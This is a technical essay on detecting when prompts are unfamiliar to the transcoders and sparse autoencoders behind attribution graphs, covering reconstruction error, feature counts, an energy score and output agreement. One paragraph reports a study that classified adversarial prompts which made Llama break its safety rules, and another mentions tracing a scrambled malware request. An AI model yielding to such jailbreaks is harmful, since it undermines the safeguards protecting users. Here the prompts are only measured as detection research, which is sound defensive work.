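Even among ordinary tokens, error depends on position. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAE error was close to zero on the first few tokens of a text and then rose. For SAEs on MLP outputs, it peaked at around the tenth token. Many prompts in circuit tracing are about that long. "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" has eight words, so the last token, where every path ends, falls near the peak. Transcoders would need to be checked for the same peak, but comparing the prompt with reference prompts of similar length would account for it either way.

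A token's position can cause the dictionary to fail outright partway through a long prompt. In an early example from 2024, SAEs for GPT-2 small were trained on 128-token passages, although the model accepts 1,024 tokens. On ordinary web text from the same source as the training data, their error stayed normal up to about position 128 and then rose steeply, especially in the early layers. The number of active features rose too. The size of the activations barely changed, so dividing the error by it would not have removed the effect.

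GPT-2 adds a different vector to the residual stream at each position, and the SAEs had not been trained on the vectors for later positions. This is a good explanation for the error just after the input layer, but a weaker one for deeper layers, where the position vector is only a small part of the activation. Lieberum and colleagues later evaluated their SAEs on longer sequences of 1,024 tokens. The risk is harder to judge for CLTs because Ameisen and colleagues evaluated their replacement model and graphs on short passages.

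Unlike the first-token effect, this is a real failure of the dictionary, so a graph of such a prompt may be unreliable. But the words may still be typical of the training data. A researcher can check this by cutting the beginning of the prompt and recomputing the errors for the same final sentences. If the errors drop sharply, the prompt's length was probably the cause.

### What does the error contain?

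Even after these corrections, error varies a great deal across ordinary text, and the variation is surprisingly regular. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the part of the activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct, which they call dark matter. They ran Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models on 300 passages from the Pile and dropped the first 200 tokens of each to exclude effects of position, which left about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

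One regression predicted the size of an SAE's reconstruction error from the activation. It accounted for 70–95% of the variance in squared error, but less in the first and last few layers. A second regression predicted the error vector itself and accounted for 15–72% of its variance. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity, the activation's size or the model's prediction loss, mostly did much worse than the full activation. In the first few layers, however, the token's identity was the best predictor, so some tokens may have large errors there in almost any context. Larger SAEs also tended to have large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

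Engels and colleagues call the part that the second regression predicts "linear error" and the remainder "nonlinear error". The linear part shrinks as the SAE grows, and they suggest it contains features the SAE has not yet learned. The nonlinear part stays roughly constant in the middle layers when the number of active features is fixed. When they trained a new SAE on each part, the one for nonlinear error left more variance unexplained (59% against 54%) and its features were slightly less interpretable. So some error may come from structure that a sparse dictionary can't capture at any size.

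A large error is therefore weak evidence that text is unfamiliar, because some kinds of activation consistently have large errors even on familiar text. An unfamiliar prompt might raise the error, but so might an ordinary prompt with many tokens of a kind that the dictionary always reconstructs badly.

The regularity does suggest a better baseline. A researcher could fit a regression on reference prompts that predicts a token's error from the transcoder's input, and then look at the excess:

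excess error = actual error − predicted error

A token with an error of 0.6 would be unremarkable if the regression predicted 0.55, but suspicious if it predicted 0.2. Comparing each token's error with its predicted error should work better than comparing it with one average for all tokens, though the regression may extrapolate badly to unfamiliar activations. Engels and colleagues used SAEs and ordinary text, so their results don't show how well the method would detect distribution shift in transcoders.

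Other work on SAEs gives more direct evidence that the training text matters. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared SAEs trained on a single domain with the general *Gemma Scope* SAEs for the same models, and reports that the specialised SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance at every level of sparsity. Some of the general SAEs' error therefore comes from their training data and is avoidable. But a specialised SAE can also use all its features on one subject, so the gap doesn't prove that the subject was unfamiliar to the general SAE.

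Suresh and colleagues find that unfamiliar inputs "often" have a larger SAE error, and their reasoning explains why this isn't always so. An SAE that can activate more features can use them to reconstruct a strange activation, which keeps the error down. A dictionary with a fixed number of active features can't do this, so more of the strange activation should be left in the error, which is likely to make error a more sensitive signal for this kind of dictionary.

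Reconstruction error may also reflect how well the language model performs on a prompt. *On the Versatility of Sparse Autoencoders for In-Context Learning*, by Cho, Kwon and Hockenmaier, reports a strong correlation between SAE reconstruction loss and the model's performance on tasks it had to learn from examples in the prompt. A large error could then mean that the prompt lies outside the dictionary's training distribution, that the model performs poorly on it, or both.

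### Does the missing part affect the output?

Engels and colleagues tested whether reconstruction error is harmless noise, using SAEs for the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B. They replaced the activations at layer 20 with the SAE's reconstructions, which worsened the model's predictions, and then added back either the linear or the nonlinear error. Each restored the predictions roughly in proportion to its size. Both therefore carry information that the model uses, even though the nonlinear error looks less like ordinary features.

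Engels and colleagues describe an earlier finding by Wes Gurnee that SAE errors harm a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size. In follow-up work, the difference disappeared when the random changes pointed in more realistic directions, from one real activation towards another. The errors still matter, but they seem about as harmful as other realistic changes of that size.

The error can also include computation that depends on earlier features, although an attribution graph treats it as a constant. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) altered some features and measured the change later in the model. Predicting that change with the exact new values of the later features but the old error vector gave a mean prediction error of 0.269. Using the new error vector reduced this to about one millionth. Engels and colleagues could predict 6–10%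 of the SAE error at one layer from the SAE outputs of the components just before it, which suggests that better methods could trace a small part of the error further back.

Most of these results concern the residual stream, where errors probably do more damage than in a transcoder. The stream carries everything that earlier layers pass to later ones, while one MLP adds only a fraction of it. For example, a transcoder might have a normalized squared error of 0.4 on an MLP whose output is a tenth as long as the stream. The error vector would then be about 63% (√0.4) as long as the MLP's output, but only about 6% as long as the stream. Lieberum and colleagues give this difference in scale as the likely reason their MLP SAEs harmed predictions less than their residual-stream SAEs, despite similar FVU. However, an attribution graph has error nodes at every layer, and their effects can add up.

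### A large error may be harmless, and a small one may not

The size of an error doesn't determine its effect on a graph, because later features respond only to particular directions. Ameisen and colleagues compute the edge from an error node to a target feature as

A(e→t) = e · r = ‖e‖ ‖r‖ cos θ

Here r is the direction, at the error's own layer and token, to which the target responds once all routes through the residual stream and the frozen attention are taken into account. θ is the angle between e and r. Suppose ‖r‖ is 1 for two errors:

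| | Length of error | cos θ | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large error, nearly at right angles to r | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Small error, nearly aligned with r | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The large error has 100 times the squared size of the small one but an eighth of its influence on the target. An error's influence also depends on attention. If no later token draws information from a position, r is zero for every target at a later position, and errors at that position can't reach the output however large they are. A typo in an irrelevant opening sentence could have no effect for this reason. But a modest error on "Dallas" could carry part of the link to "Texas", and tracing would stop at that error.

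It makes sense, then, to read the grid of reconstruction errors next to the grid of error influence. A token with a large error and little influence may well be unlike the transcoder's training data, but it does little harm to the explanation of this output. It may matter for another output, because influence changes with the output being traced even though the prompt's reconstruction errors stay the same. A token with a small error and a lot of influence deserves a closer look even if the text is ordinary.

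A token can also have little influence in the graph even if the model used it. In the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", "National" had very little influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected where the model attended. The graph holds attention fixed, so if the transcoder had reconstructed "National" badly, neither the error share nor the error grid would have shown any effect on attention.

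## Does an unfamiliar prompt switch on more features?

When a dictionary uses extra features to reconstruct a strange activation, the reconstruction error can look normal. The only sign of trouble is then in the features, which researchers can check in the same model run that gives the error.

### Three things to measure

"More features" can mean several things:

- **Feature density (L0):** the number of features active on one token, or its average over the prompt.
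- **Distinct features:** the number of features that fire on at least one token of the prompt, counting each feature once.
- **Rarity:** how seldom the active features fire on ordinary text. Each feature has a firing rate p, the share of training tokens on which it is active, and one way to score a prompt is to average −log p over its active features.

Two prompts can have the same feature density but very different numbers of distinct features. Suppose each prompt has 20 tokens and 50 active features per token, for a total of 1,000 activations. If each feature fires on an average of five tokens in the first prompt and two in the second, the first uses 200 distinct features and the second uses 500.

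Longer prompts activate more distinct features and produce graphs with more feature nodes in total. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses transcoder graphs to judge whether model-written code is correct, records the total node count as one of its inputs. To use the node count as a sign of distribution shift, a researcher would first have to divide it by the number of tokens.

### Some dictionaries fix the count in advance

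The activation function determines whether feature density can change at all. In a dictionary with six features, an ordinary token might produce encoder values of 6, 5, −1, −1, −2 and −2, a clear match to two features. An unfamiliar token might produce 1.5, 1.4, 1.2, 1.1, 0.9 and −0.5, a weak match to five features and a strong match to none.

| Activation function | Active on the ordinary token | Active on the unfamiliar token |
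|---|---|---|
| ReLU (keeps every positive value) | 2 | 5 |
| TopK with k = 2 (keeps the two largest) | 2 | 2 |
| Threshold of 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Threshold of 2 | 2 | 0 |

TopK activates the same number of features on every token, so the count gives no information about the prompt. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature, so the count can vary. BatchTopK fixes the total across a batch of tokens during training and replaces this limit with a threshold afterwards. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, found that their SAE then used a single feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. The lowest counts were on the marker at the beginning of the text.

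The last row of the table shows that an unfamiliar token can also switch on *fewer* features. If the thresholds are high, a weak match activates nothing and the whole activation ends up in the error. This may be why the graph was full of error nodes when Ameisen and colleagues traced a scrambled malware request using a JumpReLU CLT. They had pruned the graph, though, so it may have left out many weak features. Either way, a normal or low feature count doesn't suggest that a prompt is in distribution unless the error is normal too.

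Thresholds can also hide rare features, which an unfamiliar prompt may well need. Zhuo and colleagues found that the usual way of setting BatchTopK thresholds makes them too high, especially for rare features. This method estimates each threshold only from batches in which the feature fired, which are the batches where it was most active. Their BatchTopK CLT used 360 features per token in training but only 289 afterwards.

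TopK dictionaries still provide some information, because the number of distinct features and their rarity can vary. Under Cross-Layer TopK, the division of features among layers can also vary. On average, layer 16 gets 14.4 of the 360 features and layer 36 gets 0.9. An unusual division might indicate an unfamiliar prompt, though Zhuo and colleagues did not test this.

There is good evidence from image classifiers that which features are active can help identify unfamiliar inputs, even when the number of active features is fixed. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on several layers of each classifier. They compared each new image's active features and their strengths with the average for the class the classifier predicted. On a vision transformer, this separated familiar from unfamiliar kinds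 of images with an average AUC of 0.924, against 0.894 for the best of seven other methods. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input looks more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) On an older type of network, the advantage almost disappeared, at 0.896 against 0.893. The best layer also varied, and corrupted images were easier to detect in earlier layers. A language model has no such classes, so a researcher would have to compare the prompt with the average features of similar reference prompts.

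### Features that are active on most text

Some features fire on a large share of all tokens, whatever the text is about. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied features active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. To test whether these dense features were an accident of training, they removed the features' directions from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned hardly any dense features, so the original ones reflected something in the model.

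Several kinds of dense feature have a recognisable role. Some track how far a token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text, and others distinguish nouns, verbs and other content words from words like "the". In the last layers, some promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter, and one pair tracks how uncertain the model's prediction is. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features they found.

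Dense features, which each fire on more than a tenth of tokens, dilute any change in the number of active features. Figures from Sun and colleagues imply that layer 25 has about 105 of them, so at least ten must be active on an average token. Many come in opposite pairs that represent the two directions along one line. Suppose that 20 of a token's 60 active features are dense, and that an unfamiliar prompt raises the number of other active features from 40 to 52. The number of other features then rises by 30%, but the total rises by only 20%.

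Features that fire often can also cause changes unrelated to distribution shift, because some depend on a token's position and others on the model's uncertainty. One remedy is to leave them out. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), which uses SAEs to detect inputs outside a permitted subject area, discards every feature that fires more often than a chosen limit before comparing inputs. Another remedy is to give common features less weight than rare ones, as the energy score of Suresh and colleagues does.

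### Typos in a model that had never seen any

It is hard to find text that is certainly new to a large language model, so Suresh and colleagues trained a small one, an 8-layer version of GPT-2 with 25 million parameters. They trained it only on 650 million tokens of TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain practically no typos. They then trained an SAE on the residual stream of each layer, using the same stories.

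The researchers made text unfamiliar by putting one typo in each of a chosen share of the words. They swapped neighbouring letters, replaced a letter with one from a nearby key, or changed the capitalisation. The model read text one character at a time, so these changes didn't alter the number of tokens. This control is important because most language models split a misspelled word into more pieces than a correct one, which would increase the number of distinct features even if each token looked normal.

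The number of distinct features rose almost linearly with the share of misspelled words. At layer 6, it was nearly 30% higher when every word had a typo than for the clean version of the same text. The test used 50 stories, each with 50 random sets of typos, and the result varied little between sets. Suresh and colleagues call the extra features "spurious". But some of them could be useful, for example by representing several words that the misspelling might stand for, and counting features doesn't separate useful ones from spurious ones.

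### The energy score

Suresh and colleagues combine reconstruction error and feature rarity in a single number for each token:

F = ‖e‖² / s + Σ z(i) log((1 − p(i)) / p(i))

The error term is the reconstruction error relative to its training median s, so an ordinary token gets about 1. In the feature term, z(i) is the activation of feature i and p(i) is its firing rate. Inactive features have z = 0 and add nothing. For a feature with an activation of 2, the contribution depends on p as follows:

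| Firing rate p | log((1 − p) / p) | Contribution when z = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.9 | +13.8 |
| 10% | 2.2 | +4.4 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | −0.4 | −0.8 |

If features fired independently, the probability of a given pattern would be a product with one factor for each feature, which is p if the feature is on and 1 − p if it is off. Switching a feature on replaces 1 − p with p, which makes the pattern less likely by a factor of (1 − p)/p. The sum of the logarithms of these (1 − p)/p factors therefore measures how improbable the set of active features is. The contribution in the last row is negative because that feature is usually on, so it is more surprising for it to be off.

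Multiplying by z departs from this interpretation. A feature with a firing rate of 10% and an activation of 8 may be unusual only in its strength, yet it adds 17.6 to the score, more than the rare feature in the table. Features that never fired in the training sample have p = 0, which makes their contribution infinite, so the score needs a minimum value for p.

Suresh and colleagues intend the score's two terms to have a similar scale, but their mean score on clean text is 527.9. If the error term is about 1 for a typical token, as the formula implies, nearly all of that score comes from the features. Recording the two terms separately would be sensible, because a large increase in error could otherwise be too small a share of the total to notice.

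The mean scores at layer 6 do rise on text unlike the training stories:

| Text | Mean energy | Increase over clean stories |
|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, no typos | 527.9 | – |
| Modern poetry | 558.0 | 5.7% |
| TinyStories, typos in 50% of words | 568.7 | 7.7% |
| Shakespeare | 600.4 | 13.7% |

The order is plausible, since Shakespeare's English is further from a simple modern story than recent poetry is. The poetry scores also overlapped more with the training stories' scores than the Shakespeare scores did. When Suresh and colleagues repeated the typo experiment with three SAEs trained from different random starting weights, the scores were nearly identical, which is reassuring because such SAEs often learn different individual features.

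### How well does the score detect typos?

These increases look small, but what matters for detection is their size relative to the normal variation between samples. Suresh and colleagues compared the energy score with two measures that need no dictionary. Mahalanobis distance is the distance of an activation x from the average activation μ, adjusted for how much activations normally vary in each direction:

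d² = (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ)

where C is the covariance matrix of the reference activations. A small deviation counts for a lot if activations hardly ever vary in that direction. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty, and is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. These are the AUCs for separating samples with typos from clean ones:

| Measure | 20% of words with typos | 80% of words with typos |
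|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The energy score did best in both conditions, but its advantage over Mahalanobis distance was modest. Among the samples with 20% typos, the two scores were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.07), so they seem to respond to different things, although the correlation rose to 0.66 among those with 80% typos. Using both scores might catch prompts that one alone would miss, but Suresh and colleagues did not try this.

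They also tried a series of cutoffs, each a number of standard deviations (σ) above the mean score of clean samples (μ). The unfamiliar samples in this test had typos in 80% of their words:

| Cutoff | Clean samples accepted | Typo samples detected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ + 0.5σ | 70.3% | 100.0% | 85.2% |
| μ + 1.0σ | 85.2% | 100.0% | 92.6% |
| μ + 1.5σ | 93.3% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
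| μ + 2.0σ | 97.7% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| μ + 2.5σ | 99.1% | 98.2% | 98.6% |
| μ + 3.0σ | 99.8% | 88.6% | 94.2% |

Any score with a bell-shaped distribution would accept about the same share of clean samples at these cutoffs, so the detection column is more informative. Most of the heavily misspelled samples scored more than three standard deviations above the clean average. With lighter typos the two groups overlap much more, and Suresh and colleagues note that the best cutoff depends on the kind and strength of the shift.

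Different layers classified prompts in nearly the same way at 80% typos. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, ranged from 0.866 to 0.984 between pairs of layers. But high accuracy alone could explain much of this agreement, since two layers that were each 98.8% accurate would have a kappa of about 0.95 even if their errors were independent. The agreement therefore doesn't show that one layer would be enough to detect a subtler shift.

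### Larger models and other kinds of text

The effect is weaker in larger models. Suresh and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B using an existing SAE at layer 19. Mean energy rose from 771.8 on clean stories to 858.9 when 80% of the words had typos, but the two sets of scores overlapped more than in the small model. On multiple-choice questions, typos in 75% of words increased the number of active features by about 10%. Some of this increase may come from the extra tokens that misspelled words produce.

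Suresh and colleagues also tried a harder task: separating adversarial prompts that got Llama to break its safety rules from those that failed. The successful prompts activated more features on the last token. A classifier that used only the number of extra features was right 67.8% of the time, compared with 54% for always answering "failed". This isn't a clean test of familiarity, because both groups were adversarial and a prompt may fail for many reasons. But it does show that a feature count can be much less reliable when the difference between texts is less obvious than a typo in most words.

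Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, counted the active features on English web text, computer code and random tokens. They used 2.24 million tokens of each kind and an SAE from one layer of each model. The table gives the mean number per token, with the standard deviation in brackets:

| Text | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|
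| English | 52.0 (17.7) | 60.3 (16.5) |
| Code | 60.0 (19.3) | 64.3 (22.6) |
| Random tokens | 78.9 (23.6) | 78.3 (93.7) |

The average number of active features rises as the text becomes stranger, but the count varies widely between tokens. The averages for English and code differ by less than half a standard deviation in GPT-2 and about a quarter of one in Gemma. A high count on one token is therefore very weak evidence that a prompt is unfamiliar. An average over the whole prompt is more useful because some of the variation cancels out.

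Flagging any token with more than 500 active features would miss most random tokens, although Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal suggest that such a rule could catch all of them with almost no false alarms. Random tokens in Gemma activated a mean of 78.3 features, with a standard deviation of 93.7, so at most about 5% of them can have exceeded 500, even though the count reached 3,840 on a single token. In GPT-2 none did, since the maximum was 419.

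They also fixed the number of active features at 64 and looked at which ones fired. A penalty for features outside a previously recorded set was about 14 times as high on random tokens as on English in Gemma, and 8 times as high in GPT-2. This would support using rarity with TopK dictionaries, but the recorded set has a different size for random tokens than for English, so the two may not have been compared with the same set.

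Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) report in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* that harder or less familiar inputs make a model's final activation sparser. They measured sparsity in the activation's coordinates, not in a dictionary's features. The share of the activation's squared length in its largest coordinates, for example the top 10%, rose with harder maths problems, more answer options and longer contexts. The number of active features could still rise, because features are directions that need not line up with the coordinates, and a vector concentrated in a few coordinates may still take many features to reconstruct. The trend was clear only in the last layer and across whole datasets, and it was noisy for individual examples, so it offers little help in checking one prompt.

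### Would transcoders react in the same way?

None of these detection tests used transcoders. Suresh and colleagues used only residual-stream SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, which grows with total feature activation, because their method needs the number of active features to be free to vary. A transcoder's encoder also reads from the residual stream, so strange input could switch on extra features there too. But the transcoder is trained to predict only the MLP's output. If the unusual part of the input doesn't affect that output, a good transcoder needn't represent it, and the number of active features may hardly change. In that case the graph may be perfectly usable, at least for that layer.

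The small-model experiment also can't determine whether the typos were unfamiliar to the model or to the SAE, since both were trained only on clean stories. The model's activations may have become disorderly, or they may have been reasonable activations that the SAE had never learned to describe. In another experiment, the researchers finetuned the model on misspelled stories. Samples with energy scores above the 70th percentile reduced its final loss by over 3% more than samples in the lowest tenth. High scores therefore identified text the model could still learn from, which suggests that the model was at least partly responsible. To isolate the SAE's effect, researchers would need to train a model on both clean and misspelled stories and its SAE on clean stories alone.

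A related problem is that the energy can rise on a kind of text that isn't entirely new to the SAE. Llama's SAE was trained on a million real conversations with chatbots, which must contain plenty of typos, and Llama's own training data probably contained many more. The energy still rose by 11% on the misspelled stories. Those stories had typos in 80% of their words, far more than most people make, so they may still have been unusual in how many they contained.

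Typos are also an easy shift to detect because they create improbable letter sequences throughout the text, which even a spelling checker would find. A prompt about an unfamiliar area of law, written in ordinary English, may contain only a few tokens that the dictionary represents badly, and averaging over the prompt would dilute their effect. Poetry and Shakespeare are closer to this case, but Suresh and colleagues report average scores and overlapping distributions for them, not detection rates. For a particular transcoder, a researcher could rewrite some reference prompts to match the style or subject of the prompt under test and check whether the feature counts and rarity change.

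## Does the replacement model still give the original model's answer?

A simpler test than measuring error share, reconstruction error or feature counts inside the model is to compare outputs. The researcher runs the prompt through the replacement model, which has transcoders in place of all its MLPs and no error correction, and checks whether it makes the same prediction as the original model. If it doesn't, the transcoders' errors were large enough to change the answer. If it does, the transcoders have probably captured most of what matters, although the replacement model can also reach the same answer by a different mechanism.

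### Comparing two sets of predictions

To test this, the researcher runs the same prompt through both models and records the probability of every possible next token in each run. The attention patterns can differ between the runs because the replacement model recomputes them from a residual stream altered by earlier errors.

Top-1 agreement depends only on whether the most likely token is the same in both runs. KL divergence compares all the probabilities:

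KL = Σ P(i) log(P(i) / Q(i))

Here P(i) is the original model's probability for token i and Q(i) is the replacement model's. KL is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it has no upper limit. The two measures can disagree, as in this example with three possible tokens:

| | Prompt A, original | Prompt A, replacement | Prompt B, original | Prompt B, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
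| First token | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Second token | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Third token | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

On prompt A, the top token matches, but the KL divergence is about 0.55 because the replacement model gives that token a much lower probability than the original model does. On prompt B, the top token changes, but the KL divergence is only about 0.001. A researcher who checked only the top tokens would wrongly pass prompt A and wrongly reject prompt B.

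A KL value is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025), which uses a small language model adapted to predict cell types, also computes the KL divergence after removing the MLPs. The same baseline would work for a single prompt. A KL of 0.55 with the transcoders would mean that they had closed about 89% of the gap if removing the MLPs gave a KL of 5, but only about a fifth of it if removing them gave 0.7.

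The original model's design also affects KL. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports higher KL for Gemma 3 transcoders than for Llama and Qwen transcoders with a similar number of active features, and links this to an extra normalization step that Gemma 3 applies after each MLP. So KL values, like replacement scores, are comparable only when the model and dictionary are the same.

### Why the local replacement model always passes

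The local replacement model matches the original model by construction, so running this test on it can't evaluate the transcoders. Even a transcoder that output zeros for every prompt would give 100% top-1 agreement and a KL of zero, because the error nodes would contain the whole MLP output.

The check is still useful for debugging, since any difference larger than rounding error means there is a bug in the code. But a published agreement rate is evidence about a dictionary only if it was measured with the corrections turned off.

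### A 50% match on ordinary text

Ameisen and colleagues ran the test without corrections on their 18-layer model. With their largest CLT, the replacement model's top token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. Smaller CLTs and per-layer transcoders produced matches less often.

The prompts came from a random sample of passages and target tokens, but Ameisen and colleagues kept only those that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to filter out "boring" tokens such as the second half of a common phrase. This also removed the predictions that are hardest to change, so the match rate on unselected text would probably be higher. Barez and colleagues cite the match rate as about 50% of prompts from the Pile, which makes the replacement model sound worse than it is to readers who don't know about the selection.

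Ameisen and colleagues call this a "hard" evaluation, because one error anywhere in the computation can ruin the output. The 18-layer model has 17 MLPs, because its first layer has none. If each replaced MLP had an independent 4% chance of making an error serious enough to change the answer, the answer would stay the same with probability 0.96¹⁷, or about 50%. Real errors aren't independent, since each one alters the input to later layers, but the calculation shows how replacements that are usually adequate can still produce a low match rate.

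Attribution graphs don't require the replacement model to give the original model's answer, because they use the local replacement model, which keeps one layer's errors from altering the next layer's inputs. Many prompts that fail the output test may therefore still have usable graphs.

### Confident predictions survive larger errors

Top-1 agreement depends heavily on how far the leading token is ahead. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each token a score called a logit. With two candidate tokens, the difference between their logits determines their probabilities. Suppose that the transcoders' errors reduce this difference by exactly 1 on two prompts:

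| | Confident prompt | Uncertain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original probability of the top token | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Original logit difference | 2.94 | 0.20 |
| Logit difference after replacement | 1.94 | −0.80 |
| Probability after replacement | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Same top token? | Yes | No |
| KL divergence | 0.03 | 0.12 |

The disturbance is the same, but only the uncertain prompt fails, and its KL is about four times as high. KL is more informative than the top token alone, but confidence still affects it.

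Predictable tokens can make a different model look like a good replacement. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compares the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with its base model on 5 million tokens of the reasoning model's output. The two models' top predictions agreed on about 61% of tokens because many of the tokens were highly predictable. A hybrid that differed from the reasoning model only in its MLPs agreed with it on 71.5%. On text that wasn't selected for difficulty, an agreement rate of 60% or 70% therefore isn't strong evidence that transcoders imitate the original MLPs well.

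This matters for detecting distribution shift because strange text can make the original model less certain. In typo experiments by Suresh and colleagues, the model's uncertainty rose when most words contained typos. Top-1 agreement could fall on such prompts even if the transcoders worked as well as usual. To reduce this problem, a researcher can compare the prompt with reference prompts on which the original model is about equally confident, or record the change in the logit difference between the original model's two leading tokens. In the example, that change is 1 for both prompts.

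### Near-perfect agreement on agent-memory prompts

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher agreement. It traces circuits in Qwen-3 models that store facts about a user between conversations in three stages: Write extracts facts from a conversation, Manage decides whether to add a new fact or to update, delete or keep a stored one, and Read answers a question from the stored facts.

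In the smallest model, they found features with a clear causal effect on Manage but none for Write or Read. A poor dictionary could have explained the missing features, especially as the transcoders for the different model sizes weren't all of the same type. Mao and colleagues therefore measured how well the replacement model reproduced the original's predictions, using 50 prompts per stage for each model size. They computed KL over the 100 highest logits. These are the averages over the three stages:

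| Model | Transcoders | Top-1 agreement | Mean KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | Low feature density | 98.7% | 0.0004 |
| Qwen-3 4B | Standard | 97.3% | 0.0026 |
| Qwen-3 8B | Standard | 97.3% | 0.0015 |
| Qwen-3 14B | Low feature density | 98.7% | 0.0012 |

With 150 prompts per model, 98.7% agreement means two mismatches and 97.3% means four, so the differences between the models are too small to interpret. The KL values are also tiny. In a choice between two tokens, even a change in one token's probability from 90% to 89% gives a KL of about 0.0005.

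The prompts could account for much of the distance from 50%. Each one ends partway through an answer in JSON, a structured data format, which limits what can come next:

- In the Manage stage, the next word must be ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE. Even random guessing among these would match the original a quarter of the time.
- The Write prompt ends just after the word "User", so the next word is usually a verb.
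- For Read, the answer is normally among the facts in the prompt. Attention can copy information from there, and the replacement model keeps the original attention layers.

Mao and colleagues also don't describe an upper limit on confidence like the 80% limit Ameisen and colleagues used, so their prompts may include many for which the prediction would stay the same despite fairly large errors.

Another possible explanation is that the error corrections were on. Mao and colleagues don't say whether they were on in the fidelity test, and elsewhere they use "replacement model" for the version with frozen attention and normalization. With corrections on, only rounding would make the outputs differ, and rounding in the 16-bit arithmetic they used could plausibly produce tiny KL values and a few mismatches on near-ties. The quality of the transcoders gives some reason to suspect this. They come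 from the collection that Hanna and Ameisen used, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* describes the ones for Qwen-3 4B as "weak". It would be surprising if weak transcoders could replace all 36 MLPs with almost no effect on the output, even on easy prompts.

If the corrections were off, the test is reasonable evidence that the 0.6B dictionary wasn't much worse than the others on these prompts. If they were on, the dictionary could still be poor. Either way, Mao and colleagues used the scores to compare models, not to decide which prompts to trace. They did exclude prompts when another language model had judged the output wrong or the predicted token was punctuation.

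### Scoring each prompt in an image model

The rates above are averages over many prompts, whereas a check on one graph needs a score for one prompt. *DifFRACT* includes a test of this kind on FLUX.1[schnell], a diffusion model that generates images in four steps. Its authors replaced the MLPs in 16 of the model's blocks with 32 transcoders, one for text and one for images in each block, and left out the error corrections. An image model has no next token to compare, so they used the final latent, the array of numbers that the model decodes into a picture. They computed two scores for each of 512 prompts:

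| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the original latent | 0.784 | 0.796 |
| Mean squared difference | 0.479 | 0.431 |

The images usually kept the original composition and style but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. When the researchers instead used the local replacement model for a single step, the mean cosine similarity was between 0.985 and 1.000, depending on the step. They attribute the remaining difference to rounding.

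The mean is worse than the median on both scores, which suggests that some prompts scored much worse than a typical one. *DifFRACT* gives only these summary figures, so it is unclear whether the worst prompts had unusual subjects or wording. But the 512 scores could serve as a reference set. For example, if a new prompt's similarity were lower than 95% of them, a researcher would have reason to examine its graph more closely. A single top-1 comparison can't rank prompts because its only possible results are match and mismatch.

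### Is a mismatch a sign of an unfamiliar prompt?

The test takes two runs of the model and doesn't require building a graph, which Mao and colleagues report takes about four minutes for Qwen-3 8B. It also measures whether the transcoder's errors affect the model's behaviour, which reconstruction error can miss. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, a small number of the original neurons, combined with a learned linear correction, gave a lower KL than transcoders did but left much more variance unexplained. Further corrections reduced the unexplained variance without improving KL. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs therefore has little effect on the output, and finetuning that improves KL needn't improve the replacement score.

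A mismatch is stronger evidence that a prompt is unfamiliar when familiar prompts rarely fail. In the 18-layer model, familiar prompts fail 50% of the time. If unfamiliar prompts failed 80% of the time, a mismatch would be only 1.6 times as likely on an unfamiliar prompt as on a familiar one. If the familiar prompts were so predictable that only 2% failed, and 20% of unfamiliar ones did, a mismatch would be ten times as likely on an unfamiliar prompt, but four out of five unfamiliar prompts would still pass. These failure rates for unfamiliar prompts are invented. Neither Ameisen and colleagues nor Mao and colleagues compared familiar with unfamiliar text, so their tests provide no direct evidence of how well output agreement detects distribution shift.

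Comparing predictions at every token, not just the last, would make the test less coarse. A 20-token prompt then gives 20 KL values, which a researcher can compare with those at similar positions in reference prompts. The first few values may need to be left out, as *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* does with the first two positions. Each prediction depends only on the text so far, so a sudden rise in KL can indicate roughly where the problem begins. But an unusual word may not raise KL until a later prediction depends on it.

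### Finding the layer responsible

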